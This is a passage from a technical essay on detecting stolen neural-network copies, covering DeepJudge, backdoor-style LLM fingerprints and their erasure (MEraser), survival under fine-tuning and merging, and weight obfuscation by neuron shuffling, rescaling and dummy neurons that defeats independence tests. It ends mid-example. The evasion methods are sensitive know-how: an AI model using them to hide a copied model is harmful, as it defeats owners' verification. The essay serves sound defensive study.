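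In the fourth experiment, the adversary replaced the last layer of the stolen model and retrained the whole network to recognise five classes of house-number digits. Developers often reuse models for new tasks in this way, so this is hardly an attack on DeepJudge specifically. The black-box metrics could not be used because the suspect model no longer had the original labels, such as frog and lorry, but all four white-box metrics identified the copy. Chen and colleagues found that the distances barely grew when they used 40% more data for the transfer. However, Park and colleagues used a high learning rate for the transferred copies that DeepJudge missed, and two of the metrics were more than twice their thresholds, so the white-box metrics may not identify copies after heavier retraining.

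### How much the verdicts depended on access

Chen and colleagues count all four copies as caught, but the first three are caught only if the tester can use all six metrics. The copy trained on black-box cases and the adversarially trained copy each received four votes out of six, all from white-box metrics. A tester with only black-box access and the original test cases would have cleared both copies, because neither of the two black-box metrics flagged either one.

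White-box metrics alone would not have caught the last of the three copies, the one trained on white-box test cases. It got two of the four white-box votes, one too few, and the black-box metrics decided the verdict. An adversary with both sets of test cases could therefore train against both at once. If the two effects added up, the copy would get only two of the six votes and escape detection. Chen and colleagues did not report such a trial, and the copy might have been too inaccurate to be worth stealing.

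The DeepJudge paper tested the two watermarks and IPGuard against similar attacks and concluded that only DeepJudge survived. The comparison favors DeepJudge because it used six measurements and both kinds of access, while each rival used one measurement and one kind of access. The signature in the weights also survived adversarial training with only 4% of its bits wrong, and transfer with 6% wrong. Whether a method survived adversarial training depended mostly on whether the tester could see inside the model.

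### New test cases and different seeds

Chen and colleagues proposed a fix for each of the two failures of black-box testing. They countered the copy trained on exposed cases by generating new cases from new seeds, and RobD again separated copies from independent models. This works because fine-tuning on a limited set of images corrects the model only on and near those images. Elsewhere, the copy's decision boundaries still roughly match those of the owner's model, so new images that cross them expose the same inherited mistakes.

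New cases of the same kind would not help against adversarial training, because it moves the boundary away from ordinary images in general. Chen and colleagues instead replaced the high-confidence seeds with low-confidence ones, and RobD recovered again. They tentatively suggest that low-confidence images already lie near a boundary, so the permitted alteration can push more of them across the copy's boundary, even after it has been smoothed.

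Suppose PGD can move any image by 3 units. An image that starts 2.5 units from the boundary of the owner's model can get only 0.5 units past it, while one that starts 0.5 units away can get 2.5 units past. If adversarial training has pushed the copy's boundary outwards by 1 unit, the copy labels the first image correctly but still gets the second wrong. Choosing seeds closer to the owner's boundary is therefore another way to place test cases further past it, and it brings back the risk of fooling independent models as well.

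For the CIFAR-10 model, Yang and colleagues found that high-confidence images produced 57 test cases that satisfied their formula, medium-confidence images three, and low-confidence images none. An image that one model classifies with low confidence often gets low confidence from other models too, which leaves little room for a test case that fools only the copies. Yet with high-confidence seed images, their method reached an AUC of 0.983 against adversarial training, even though they designed the test without any adversarially trained sample copies. Setting the distance separately for each image seems a better answer than switching to low-confidence images.

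Geng and colleagues included three adversarially trained copies among the nine they used to choose test cases and thresholds. Their test's AUC was 0.929 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.545, barely better than guessing, on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with many more classes. Preparing for a known attack helps, but it hasn't solved the problem.

RobD's weakness with inaccurate models also weakens the evidence for the low-confidence repair. The adversarially trained copy was about ten points less accurate than the independent models, so it would probably do worse on doubtful images even if it were not a copy. To rule out accuracy as the explanation, a tester needs independent models that have had the same adversarial training and lost similar accuracy. Chen and colleagues trained all their independent models without it, so some of the separation the repair recovered between the copy and the independent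 models may reflect poor accuracy rather than copying.

### Does the owner have the advantage?

Chen and colleagues concluded from the first repair that the owner has "a clear advantage in the arms race" against attacks that rely on fine-tuning, because new test cases are quick to make, whereas the adversary has to fine-tune or retrain a model. Generating black-box cases from 1,000 CIFAR-10 seeds took 3.7 seconds, and generating a set of white-box cases took 20 minutes. The tester also has to run the independent models on the new cases to set new thresholds, but those models already exist.

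No timings are reported for the adversary's side. Fine-tuning a network this small on part of its data also takes little computation, so the difference in computation alone would not deter anyone. The stronger part of the argument is that an adversary has to commit to a set of weights before seeing the next test cases, and the owner needs only one good test of those weights.

That advantage depends on the test cases being secret when the suspect answers them. Geng and colleagues assume this when they describe the adversary. *Encrypted Fingerprinting for Reliable LLM Ownership Verification*, the paper that introduces *iSeal* (2025), considers thieves who collude to obtain a query and its expected response, then train the model to forget the pair. In a black-box test, the tester has to send the inputs to the suspect's operator to get answers. An operator who keeps logs and can pick out the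 unusual images then has everything the first attack needs except the correct labels, which a person could supply by looking at the images. It is safest to assume that each batch works once against each operator, and perhaps only once altogether if operators talk to each other or the owner has to disclose the cases in court.

The supply of seeds is also limited. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, enough for ten separate batches of 1,000, and later batches would have to use images the owner's model is less confident about. An owner can find more images, but as an adversary trains on one exposed batch after another, the process becomes increasingly close to adversarial training. At some point, new batches from the same generator would stop working.

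The owner also needs continued access to the suspect model. If anyone can download the model, the owner can keep a copy that the adversary can't change and test it again years later. But the operator of a hosted service can block the owner's account or replace the model after the first complaint. Chen and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for downloadable models, where the tester has white-box access anyway, and weakest for the hosted services that black-box tests are meant for.

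Finally, generating test cases quickly is useful only if they still separate copies from independent models. Once adversarial training has defeated PGD cases made from high-confidence seeds, the owner gains nothing by making more of them in 3.7 seconds. The owner needs a different method, and the methods that hold up better can take longer to run. On a mid-sized image classifier, Yang and colleagues needed 33 minutes to generate their test cases. IPGuard took about a minute, and using images that the owner's model naturally gets wrong took 20 seconds, but those two were among the methods that adversarial training weakened most. Half an hour is still a short time to run a method, but inventing it took much longer, and an owner cannot count on a new one being available when an old one fails.

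Nasery and colleagues bypassed ten fingerprinting schemes for language models while keeping the models highly useful. They exploited weaknesses in the design of each scheme, so new fingerprints from the same scheme would not have removed those weaknesses.

Easy renewal also creates a risk for honest operators. An owner who dislikes a verdict can change the seeds and test again. If each test had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging an independent model, and the tests were unrelated, ten tests would flag it at least once nearly 10% of the time. A verdict reached on the tenth attempt is therefore much weaker evidence than the same verdict on the first, so whoever judges it needs to know how many tests came before. This is one reason to fix a renewal routine in advance.

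## Further training and merging

DeepJudge worked well on image classifiers that had been lightly fine-tuned. But people often train language models much further or merge them with others, and testers look for different evidence of copying in language models. How well that evidence survives depends mainly on where it is.

An owner can train a fingerprint into a model as a set of secret questions with secret answers. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the rules of two such schemes that appear in almost every comparison. Instructional Fingerprinting uses eight questions and counts the model as a copy if any of them produces the secret answer. Chain & Hash uses ten questions, picks each answer from a list of 256 with a cryptographic function, and requires at least two matches.

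An owner can instead spread the evidence across many of the model's answers, for example by teaching it facts about an invented family or making it use certain words slightly more often. No single answer proves much, so the tester combines many. The weights also contain evidence that the owner did not have to add, but using it requires white-box access.

### Why a memorised answer can disappear

Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the training examples. Examples of legal advice require grammar, general knowledge and the ability to follow instructions, so fine-tuning on them tends to preserve those abilities. But they don't include the secret questions, so if an update disturbs the weights that produce a secret answer, no later example corrects the damage. Losing that answer doesn't make the model worse at anything a customer would notice.

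Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *MEraser* that the form of a fingerprint also affects how well it survives further training. Chain & Hash gives each question its own answer, which they believe relies on a narrow pathway that new training easily overwrites. Instructional Fingerprinting trains the model to give the same answer to several questions, and this was harder to overwrite in their trials.

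Merging weakens a memorised answer by dilution. People usually merge models that share a base, since averaging the weights of unrelated models tends to ruin both. Suppose the owner's model is the base plus some changes F, which include the fingerprint, and the other model is the same base plus changes P. If the owner's model has a share α in the average, then

merged model = α(base + F) + (1 − α)(base + P) = base + αF + (1 − α)P

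Merging leaves the base intact but shrinks F. Suppose the base scores an ordinary answer 6 points above the secret one, and F adds 10 points to the secret one. If scores changed in proportion to the weights (which is only roughly true) and P had no effect, the secret answer would lead by 10α − 6 points, which is 4 points in the owner's model and 1 point at a share of 70%. Below 60%, the secret answer would score lower than the ordinary one, and a model that always picks its top-scoring answer would stop giving it. A memorised answer can therefore disappear quite suddenly while most of the model's abilities, which come from the base, remain.

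In the same formula, both parents contain the base, so finding the base in a merged model's weights doesn't show which fine-tuned version went into it. Finding the base would be enough for Meta in a case like Miqu-70B's, but Mistral would need evidence of its own later changes.

### Conflicting results for the same fingerprints

Four papers report fine-tuning models that carried these two fingerprints: those by Sun and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, *KinGuard* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), and *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2026). Percentages in the table are the share of secret questions that still worked.

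| Trial | Model | Further training | Instructional Fingerprinting | Chain & Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, Tian and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B | Alpaca, ShareGPT or Dolly | 0% | 0% |
| Xu, Tian and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Alpaca, ShareGPT or Dolly | 12.5–87.5% | 0–10% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Guanaco (300 examples) or ShareGPT (6,000) | 100% | 0% |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B | Alpaca, Dolly, French chats or maths | Verified in 3 of 4 trials | Verified in 2 of 4 trials |
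| Fu and colleagues | Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B | Alpaca-GPT4 (52,000 examples) | 100% | 100% |

Chain & Hash disappeared in some of these trials and remained fully intact in others. One likely reason is a difference in how firmly the researchers embedded the fingerprint. Fu and colleagues updated every weight in the model, whereas Sun and colleagues used LoRA, which needs less computation because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The data used for further training also matter. In Sun and colleagues' trials, Chain & Hash survived training on maths problems and French chats but not on Alpaca or Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers.

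Each result also makes the reporting paper's own method look better. Xu, Tian and colleagues propose a rival fingerprint, and so does *PREE* (2025), which likewise found both older schemes close to zero after LoRA fine-tuning. Fu and colleagues propose a rival attack, which looks better if ordinary fine-tuning achieves nothing. Researchers have many settings to choose from, and their choices can favor their own method without anyone misreporting a result, so a tester shouldn't rely on a survival rate from someone else's trial.

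### Evidence spread through knowledge or habits

KinGuard tests whether a suspect model has private knowledge that was trained into the original. Xu, Tian and colleagues created more than 300 private texts about six members of two invented families, and trained models on them for 300 passes. They give the suspect model the first half of a text and measure how closely its continuation matches the wording of the real second half. They then do the same with ordinary texts. The score is the probability that a private text gets a closer match than an ordinary one, so a model that wasn't trained on the private texts should score about 50%. The one such model in the paper scored 55%.

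After two passes of LoRA fine-tuning on Alpaca (52,000 examples), ShareGPT (6,000) or Dolly (15,000), KinGuard scored 92–100% on Qwen2.5 and 73–81% on Llama 3. On Llama 2 it scored 69%, 98% and 62%, respectively. The paper compares these scores with Chain & Hash's zeros, but the scales differ, because the score that means no evidence is near zero for Chain & Hash and near 50% for KinGuard. The 62% is only slightly above the unrelated model's 55%, and one unrelated model isn't enough to show how much such scores normally vary.

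ProFlingo needs no training and searches for odd prompts that make the owner's model give a chosen answer. On Llama 2, the only model where the paper compares it with KinGuard, these prompts still worked 100%, 74% and 74% of the time on the three datasets. Those rates are higher than KinGuard's on two of the datasets and were measured on a stricter scale, although the paper says that KinGuard consistently beats ProFlingo.

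Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ForgetMark*, do the reverse and make a model forget. They choose 100 questions that it answers confidently, then train it to avoid those answers while keeping its other abilities. A suspect model that also fails to give the answers is probably a copy. This evidence fades steadily as Mistral 7B gets more training on UltraChat, a collection of conversations:

| Fine-tuning steps | Answers still suppressed, judged by probability | Judged by text alone |
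|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 82% |
| 5,000 | 61% | 55% |
| 20,000 | 23% | 18% |

Xu, Zhang and colleagues consider this recovery inherent to unlearning, which seems to hide knowledge more than remove it. Their table is more useful than a single survival rate because it shows roughly when the test stops working. ForgetMark relies on the absence of expected answers, which is a weakness because a suspect model that refuses to answer, or that someone has fine-tuned to reply in French, would also fail to give them. The tester therefore needs control models that are independent but have the same habits.

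Sun and colleagues' own method, PROSE, trains a model to end its maths answers with sentences that follow private patterns of meaning, whatever the wording. The test still identified the model after fine-tuning on all four datasets in the table above. But Sun and colleagues say they mainly considered attackers who don't know the patterns, and they leave to future work the case where someone who has learned some of the patterns tries to remove them.

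### Refusal vectors

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use a habit that most published chat models already have, which is refusing harmful requests. They give a model harmful and harmless prompts, average its activations for each group, and calculate the difference at each layer:

refusal direction = (harmful average − harmless average) ÷ length of that difference

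The fingerprint is the average of these directions over the middle layers. The test compares two models by the cosine of the angle between their fingerprints, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The evidence comes from behaviour, but measuring it requires white-box access.

Fine-tuned versions of seven base models had similarities of 0.68 to 0.93 with their base, and merged versions had similarities of 0.67 to 0.79. Independently trained models had similarities close to zero. In a larger trial, the method also matched all 76 derivatives to the right one of six families. This is easier than deciding whether an accusation of copying is true, because every model in the trial belonged to one of the families. Xu and Sheng suggest a cut-off of 0.2 for rejecting models from outside the families, which worked on the unrelated models they had already measured.

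More drastic changes weaken the evidence. A pruned version of Llama 3.1 had similarities of only about 0.3 with other models from the same family. For two models with their safety training undone, similarity dropped to about 0.5, still well above that of unrelated models. People often remove refusals simply because they dislike them, so this popular modification can weaken the evidence even when nobody is trying to hide a copy. Xu and Sheng chose derivatives by number of "likes" on Hugging Face and say they have not tested an attack aimed at the refusal direction itself.

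### What merging does in practice

Xu, Zhang and colleagues merged fingerprinted versions of Mistral 7B with Mistral's own instruction-tuned model. These are their results for task arithmetic, which adds the two models' changes to the base in chosen proportions, as in the formula above:

| Share of the fingerprinted model | Instructional Fingerprinting | Chain & Hash | ForgetMark |
|---|---|---|---|
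| 70% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 60% | 87.5% | 10% | 100% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 0% | 100% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 89% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 11% |

All three collapse over a short range, as the dilution argument predicts, though at different shares. The results also depend on the merging method. TIES drops the smallest changes and, where the models change a weight in opposite directions, keeps only the dominant direction. With TIES, Chain & Hash fell to 10% even when the fingerprinted model had a 90% share, while ForgetMark stayed at 100% when the fingerprinted model had only a 10% share. The ForgetMark result needs an ordinary Mistral merged in the same way as a control, to check that the merging itself doesn't suppress the answers.

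Other trials gave conflicting results on which fingerprints survive. Xu, Tian and colleagues merged Llama 2 with WizardMath, a version of Llama 2 trained for mathematics, using task arithmetic, TIES and a variant of each that randomly drops some of the changes. KinGuard stayed near 100%, while both older schemes quickly disappeared. Zhang and colleagues merged the same two models by task arithmetic and found that Instructional Fingerprinting disappeared but Chain & Hash kept 60–80% of its answers. *EverTracer* reports that Chain & Hash was greatly weakened even when the fingerprinted model made up 70% of the merge.

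In Fu and colleagues' trials, Chain & Hash survived every merge. Instructional Fingerprinting on Qwen2.5 vanished when the models were mixed equally but survived fully when they were mixed 4:6 or 6:4, a pattern that simple dilution can't explain. These results don't support any general ranking of the schemes.

Some merging trials are also mild. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* reports perfect detection for every mixture of Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-1.7B. But the second model is a further-trained version of the first, so every mixture descends entirely from the owner's model. Merging with a less closely related model would be a harder trial.

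### Deliberate erasure

MEraser is Zhang and colleagues' method for removing memorised questions and answers. It trains the model further in two short stages, first to loosen the links between particular prompts and answers, then to repair the damage to the model's general performance. The thief doesn't need to know the secret questions. With fewer than 1,000 training examples, MEraser reduced the detection rate of three fingerprinting schemes from 100% to 0% on three models of about 7 billion weights.

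The effect on the model depended on which fingerprint was removed. Zhang and colleagues measured it by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. After they removed Instructional Fingerprinting, perplexity rose from 4.80 to 7.31 for Llama 2 and from 4.26 to 9.10 for AmberChat, though scores on ordinary tasks dropped only slightly. When they removed Chain & Hash, perplexity fell, apparently because inserting the fingerprint had harmed the model and the later training undid some of that harm.

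Fu and colleagues repeated the attack on other models and removed 90–100% of the secret answers, but had to adjust its settings for each scheme. A thief who doesn't know which scheme the owner used can't easily choose the right settings, and can't check whether the erasure worked. The thief can still train for longer to be safe and accept a worse model. An owner who relies only on a few memorised answers should therefore expect a determined thief to remove them.

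### Evidence in the weights

Evidence of copying in the weights survives further training much better. Llemma, a model for mathematics, descends from Llama 2 through Code Llama. The training that followed Llama 2 used about 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% of the number Meta used to train Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues still found the link, with a p-value too small for standard computer arithmetic to represent. On the same tests, four models unrelated to Llama 2 had unremarkable p-values between 0.16 and 0.88.

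The fine-tuning in the fingerprint trials was much smaller. Two passes through Alpaca come to 52 million tokens, even at a generous 500 tokens per example, and Llemma's further training used more than 14,000 times as many. A thief who trained a stolen model that heavily would lose much of the saving that made theft attractive.

Zhu and colleagues' test, which the next section explains, relies on neurons keeping their places during training, but nothing similar keeps a model's answers from changing. When Zhu and colleagues compared the models' next-token probabilities using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure DeepJudge also uses, Llemma looked less like Llama 2 than three of the four unrelated models did.

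Weight evidence also survives more typical further training. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared more than 110 pairs of downloadable models. All four weight-based methods they tried gave high scores to pairs that shared a base model. They criticize an older method, AWM, for giving similarly low scores to unrelated models and to different sizes in the same series. For copy detection, this may be the right result, since two sizes that a company trained separately are not copies of each other.

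### What the tester should record

"Survives fine-tuning" means little without the amount and kind of training. Testers should record the data, the number of tokens and passes, the learning rate, and whether the training updated all the weights or used LoRA. For a merge, they should also record the other model, its ancestry, the merging method and the share each model contributed. Ideally, they should test at several points, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues did, and continue until the test fails or the model is no longer worth stealing.

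A tester needs a realistic measure of utility to decide when a model is no longer worth stealing. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, re-examined a fingerprint that makes a model favour a secret set of words when it writes French. The fingerprint lowered the model's accuracy on French benchmark tasks only from 64% to 61%, but it raised the perplexity of the model's stories from 4.63 to 28.27 and lowered another model's rating of their quality from 7.76 to 3.73. Measuring only accuracy could likewise understate how much an evasion damages a model, so a tester should also measure open-ended writing.

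The tester should also report how many modified copies the test catches at a fixed false-positive rate, because the percentage of secret answers that still work is not enough to show how strong the evidence is. Suppose an independent model answered each of the ten Chain & Hash questions with a random entry from the list of 256. It would match at least one secret answer about 4% of the time, but at least two less than 0.1% of the time. One surviving answer (10%) is therefore weak evidence of copying, while two (20%) are strong evidence.

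For PROSE, Sun and colleagues chose a false-positive rate of 0.1% and calculated how many of 100 answers must show the private patterns:

threshold = M·p + √(M/2 · ln(1/r))

Here M is the number of answers, p is the highest rate at which an independent model might show the patterns by chance, and r is the permitted false-positive rate. With M = 100, p = 0.0295 and r = 0.001, the threshold is 22 after rounding up. A tester who saw no matches in 100 answers from independent models would get p = 0.0295 at 95% confidence, so the 0.1% false-positive rate depends on a much less certain estimate. Fine-tuning can also change p, because an independent model trained on the same data as the suspect may show similar patterns. As with adversarial training, the independent models need the same treatment as the suspect.

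## Disguising the weights without changing the behaviour

Llemma's weights still linked it to Llama 2 after heavy further training, because ordinary training leaves each neuron in its place. But a copier can rearrange the neurons after training. This takes very little computation and no data, and it doesn't change any of the model's answers.

### One function, many sets of weights

A network's answers depend on the combined effect of its weights, and many different sets of weights have the same combined effect. For example, a tiny network might have two inputs, x and y, and two hidden neurons that use ReLU, a common non-linear function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

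neuron 1 = ReLU(2x − y)

neuron 2 = ReLU(x + 3y)

output = 2 · neuron 1 − neuron 2

Now swap the two neurons, together with their weights in the last line. Then multiply the new neuron 1's incoming weights by ten and divide its outgoing weight by ten, and do the opposite for neuron 2:

neuron 1 = ReLU(10x + 30y)

neuron 2 = ReLU(0.2x − 0.1y)

output = 20 · neuron 2 − 0.1 · neuron 1

For x = 3 and y = 1, the results are:

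| Version | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output | Average distance from the original neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Reordered | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Reordered and rescaled | 60 | 0.5 | 4 | 30.25 |

The outputs agree for every other input too, because ReLU of ten times a number is ten times ReLU of that number, and the smaller outgoing weight cancels the ten. The last column is DeepJudge's neuron output distance (NOD), which compares neurons in the same position. An exact copy should score 0, but this one scores 30.25, and a factor above ten would raise the score further.

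A tester can't try every order. Three neurons have only six possible orders, but one layer of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 has 11,008 hidden neurons, and their number of possible orders has nearly 40,000 digits. The model has 32 such layers, and a copier can shuffle each one separately.

Which disguises work depends on the architecture. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) points out that rescaling would change GPT-2's answers, because GPT-2 uses a smoother function than ReLU. Llama models allow more disguises, and Zhu and colleagues list six changes that leave a Llama model's output the same. One is a rotation, which mixes the numbers passed between layers and adjusts the surrounding weights to undo the mixing.

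### Dummy neurons against DeepJudge

A copier can also add neurons. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) defines dummy neurons as a group of extra neurons that leaves a model's output the same for every input, and describes three ways to build them. NeuronZero adds neurons that contribute nothing because their incoming or outgoing weights are all zero. NeuronClique adds groups of neurons whose contributions cancel out. NeuronSplit replaces one original neuron with several that together make the same contribution.

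Yan and colleagues mainly tested the attack on nine white-box watermarks. Most of the detection procedures stopped running because the added neurons had changed the size of the layer holding the watermark. The researchers then added a repair step to detection that discards the neurons with the smallest weights until the layer is the expected size. Most of the watermarks were still unreadable, usually after the copier had added fewer than 5% extra neurons. The models performed exactly as well as before. The attack needs no training and no knowledge of the watermark, but the larger model takes slightly more computation to run.

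They also tried the dummy neurons on DeepJudge's four white-box metrics, using Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 thresholds. Without the repair step there was nothing to measure. These are the distances with it:

| Metric | Threshold | NeuronZero | NeuronClique | NeuronSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOD | 1.79 | 3.82 | 259.20 | 0.03 |
| NAD | 6.14 | 113.78 | 8.1 | 1.31 |
| LOD | 6.89 | 8.16 | 1309.98 | 1.61 |
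| LAD | 3.01 | 3.17 | 7.97 | 0.88 |
| Votes for "copy" | | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

NeuronZero and NeuronClique evaded all four metrics, while NeuronSplit evaded none. Yan and colleagues call these results preliminary, and two of NeuronZero's distances are only just over the threshold. Chen and colleagues' figures suggest that NAD is a percentage, which would make NeuronZero's NAD of 113.78 impossible, so the two papers may have used different scales.

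NeuronSplit probably failed because its replacement neurons keep the incoming weights of the neuron they replace. A replacement that stays in the old position therefore produces the old output there. Shuffling the layer afterwards should remove that similarity, and Yan and colleagues describe shuffling as part of their full attack, so the 0.03 gives an owner little reassurance.

The disguise can make DeepJudge's overall verdict less accurate when the tester has more access. A disguised copy gives the same answers as before, so if the copier has changed nothing else, both black-box metrics are exactly zero. A tester with only black-box access would catch the copy by two votes to none, but a tester using all six metrics would get two votes out of six and clear it. If the copier had first trained the model on exposed black-box test cases, the copy should get no votes at all.

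DeepJudge's white-box metrics compare neurons by position, so a copier can evade them by rearranging the neurons in a layer. The metrics were robust against training, and Chen and colleagues had argued that an adversary could hardly change the on-off states of all the hidden neurons without retraining the model. That may be true, but rearranging the neurons moves them without changing what they do. The evidence is still in the weights, so the tester needs a comparison that doesn't rely on position.

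Yan and colleagues considered how a defender might undo the disguise. Software that looks for unusual neurons detected NeuronZero's dummy neurons fairly easily and had the least success with NeuronSplit's. A defender who knew exactly how the attack worked, but had no copy of the original model, could remove every dummy neuron and still not read the watermarks, because the copier had also rescaled the weights by unknown factors. A defender with the original model could recover both the order of the neurons and the scale of the weights, with some extra computation. A copy-detection test always has the owner's model to compare against, whereas watermark detectors often have to work without it.

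### Aligning the neurons before comparing them

The usual way to recover the neurons' order is to pair each neuron in one model with the most similar neuron in the other. In the small network above, neuron 1 originally had incoming weights (2, −1). The disguised network has neurons with incoming weights (10, 30) and (0.2, −0.1). The cosine of the angle between (2, −1) and (0.2, −0.1) is 1, compared with −0.14 for (10, 30), so neuron 1 is paired with the neuron whose weights are (0.2, −0.1). Rescaling doesn't affect this match because the cosine doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths. For a whole layer, standard software finds the set of pairs with the highest total similarity.

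Alignment works well against reordering and rescaling. Thakur and Khoury tested a version of the Re-Basin alignment method extended to handle rescaling, and it separated copies from independent models perfectly under every disguise they tried. It took 388 milliseconds per pair of language models with 30 million weights each. The time grows with the cube of the layer width, so large models take much longer.

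Alignment also makes unrelated models look more alike because it selects the best available pairs, and the problem grows as the alignment is given more freedom. When Zhu and colleagues searched for the rotation that best lined up two models, the search also found rotations that aligned independent models, which made the method unreliable. A tester who aligns the suspect model therefore has to align the independent models in the same way before setting a threshold, or use a statistical test that accounts for the matching.

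### The Stanford independence tests

Zhu and colleagues at Stanford built two kinds of test. Both start from the null hypothesis that the two models' weights are statistically independent. Their definition of independence treats only the starting weights as random. The training data, its order and every other choice count as fixed parts of the training procedure, so the tests can't detect distillation.

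The permutation test uses the freedom to reorder neurons as a source of comparisons. The tester makes T shuffled versions of the owner's model, which all give the same answers as the original, and measures how similar each one is to the suspect model. Then

p = (1 + number of shuffled versions at least as similar to the suspect as the real one) / (T + 1)

Suppose T is 99. If the suspect is a copy, its neurons line up with the owner's in their real order and with none of the 99 shuffled versions, so p is 1/100. If the suspect is independent, the real order is no more likely to line up than a shuffled one, so its rank among the 100 versions is random.

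These p-values are exact, meaning that an independent suspect gets a p-value of 0.01 or less exactly 1% of the time. This holds because the starting weights of all hidden neurons in a layer come from the same random distribution, so every order of the neurons is equally likely at the start. The usual training methods also treat neurons the same regardless of position, so shuffling them before training gives the same result as shuffling them afterwards. The owner was therefore just as likely to end up with any of the shuffled versions as with the actual model.

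The proof makes no assumption about how the suspect model was trained, so in a dispute the owner doesn't need to trust the other side's account. It does assume that the owner's training treated neurons alike, and it would not hold for a method that gave each neuron position its own learning rate.

Comparing against shuffled versions also makes the plain distance between two models' weights a usable measure. Earlier researchers had rejected it because they found it was sometimes larger for related pairs than for unrelated ones. When Zhu and colleagues used it in the permutation test, it identified every related pair. They suspect that the shuffled versions supply the right scale for each comparison.

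With 99 shuffles, p can never fall below 0.01, and getting to one in a million would take a million shuffles. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a faster version. It pairs the neurons in a layer by cosine similarity and checks whether each one's partner is in the same position:

r = 1 − 6 · Σ(i − partner's position)² / (h(h² − 1))

Here i is a neuron's position, h is the number of neurons in the layer, and the sum is over all of them. The result, r, is Spearman's rank correlation. It equals 1 if every neuron is paired with the one in its own position, and is close to 0 if the partners are in random order, as expected for independent models. A standard formula converts r into a p-value for the layer, and another combines the p-values across layers. The first formula is an approximation, so the smallest p-values are not reliable as exact probabilities.

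They tried the tests on 21 public models with the same architecture as the 7-billion-weight Llama. These form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related and 141 independent. The permutation test gave all 69 related pairs the lowest possible value, 0.01, and the faster test gave them all values below 10⁻³⁰⁷. Values for the independent pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be.

They also trained two models with the same architecture, data and training method, which differed only in their starting weights and the order of their data. This is about as hard as a fair test of false positives can be. At four points during training, the faster test's p-values were between 0.12 and 0.82.

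### Why reordering defeats the exact test, and what replaces it

A copier who shuffles the neurons after training removes the pattern these tests detect. Each neuron in the copy still has an obvious partner in the owner's model, but the partners are now in random positions, so r is close to 0. Zhu and colleagues disguised Llama 2 by shuffling its neurons and applying a rotation. The disguised model gave the same answers as the original, but the faster test failed to detect the copy, with p-values of 0.52 using weights and 0.32 using activations.

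The proof still holds after such a disguise, but it only limits false positives. A very low p-value is strong evidence that a model is a copy, whoever trained it, although a high p-value doesn't rule out copying if the operator might have rearranged the weights.

The replacement, which Zhu and colleagues call the matching test, takes advantage of how Llama models build their hidden units. Each unit multiplies two numbers, a "gate" value and an "up" value, and each of these has its own incoming weights:

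unit = σ(gate weights · input) × (up weights · input)

where σ is a non-linear function. Anyone who moves a unit's gate weights has to move its up weights to the same place, or the wrong numbers will be multiplied together and the answers will change. The tester pairs the units of the two models by their gate values, pairs them again by their up values, and calculates the rank correlation between the two pairings.

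Suppose a copier moves units 1, 2 and 3 to positions 3, 1 and 2. Pairing by gate values gives 3, 1, 2, and so does pairing by up values, so the two pairings correlate perfectly. The tester doesn't need to know the shuffle. With an independent model, pairing by gate values might give 2, 3, 1 and pairing by up values 1, 3, 2, because its units don't really correspond to the original's.

Because reordering doesn't affect this test, it can no longer get exact p-values from shuffled versions of the owner's model. Shuffling changes both pairings in the same way and leaves the correlation unchanged, so the shuffled versions provide no useful comparison. Two unrelated models could also agree for reasons other than copying. For example, if both had a few units that respond strongly to almost any text, both pairings might match those units with each other.

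In practice the results look like p-values. For the 141 independent pairs, they were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, and for every related pair they were below 10⁻³⁰⁷. They stayed that low for disguised versions of Llama 2 and two of its fine-tuned descendants, while the faster exact test gave those models values between 0.24 and 0.86, which are no evidence of a relationship.

With an even spread, about one independent pair in twenty will fall below 0.05. Llama 2 and the original Llama, which count as independent, scored 0.049, and the pair of near-identical models scored 0.027 at one point in training. Related pairs score so low that a tester can and should use a far stricter threshold. But 141 pairs are too few to show that a value below one in a million really is that rare among independent models, so nobody should present such a value in court as the probability of a coincidence.

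Zhu and colleagues couldn't list every possible disguise, so they simulated a stronger adversary. In Vicuna, a fine-tuned Llama 2, they replaced one layer of hidden units at a time with a new layer twice as wide, trained from random weights to imitate the old one. The matching test still connected each new layer to Llama 2. The weakest result was a p-value of about 10⁻²⁶, for a layer that imitated the original poorly, and the others were all below 10⁻¹⁷⁰. This suggests that a layer trained to do the same job tends to develop similar units, at least when the rest of the model stays fixed.

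The matching test also still works after many changes of architecture. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, and the test identified which of the larger model's 32 layers each of the smaller model's 28 layers came from. For GPT-2, which has no gates, Zhu and colleagues trained a gated layer to imitate the original one in each model and then compared the imitations. A fine-tuned GPT-2 scored about 10⁻⁶¹, and the independently trained GPT-1 scored 0.36.

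### Measuring what the disguise can't change

A tester can avoid alignment altogether by calculating something that the disguise leaves unchanged. In the small network, multiply each neuron's incoming weights by its outgoing weight and add up the results:

original: 2 · (2, −1) − 1 · (1, 3) = (3, −5)

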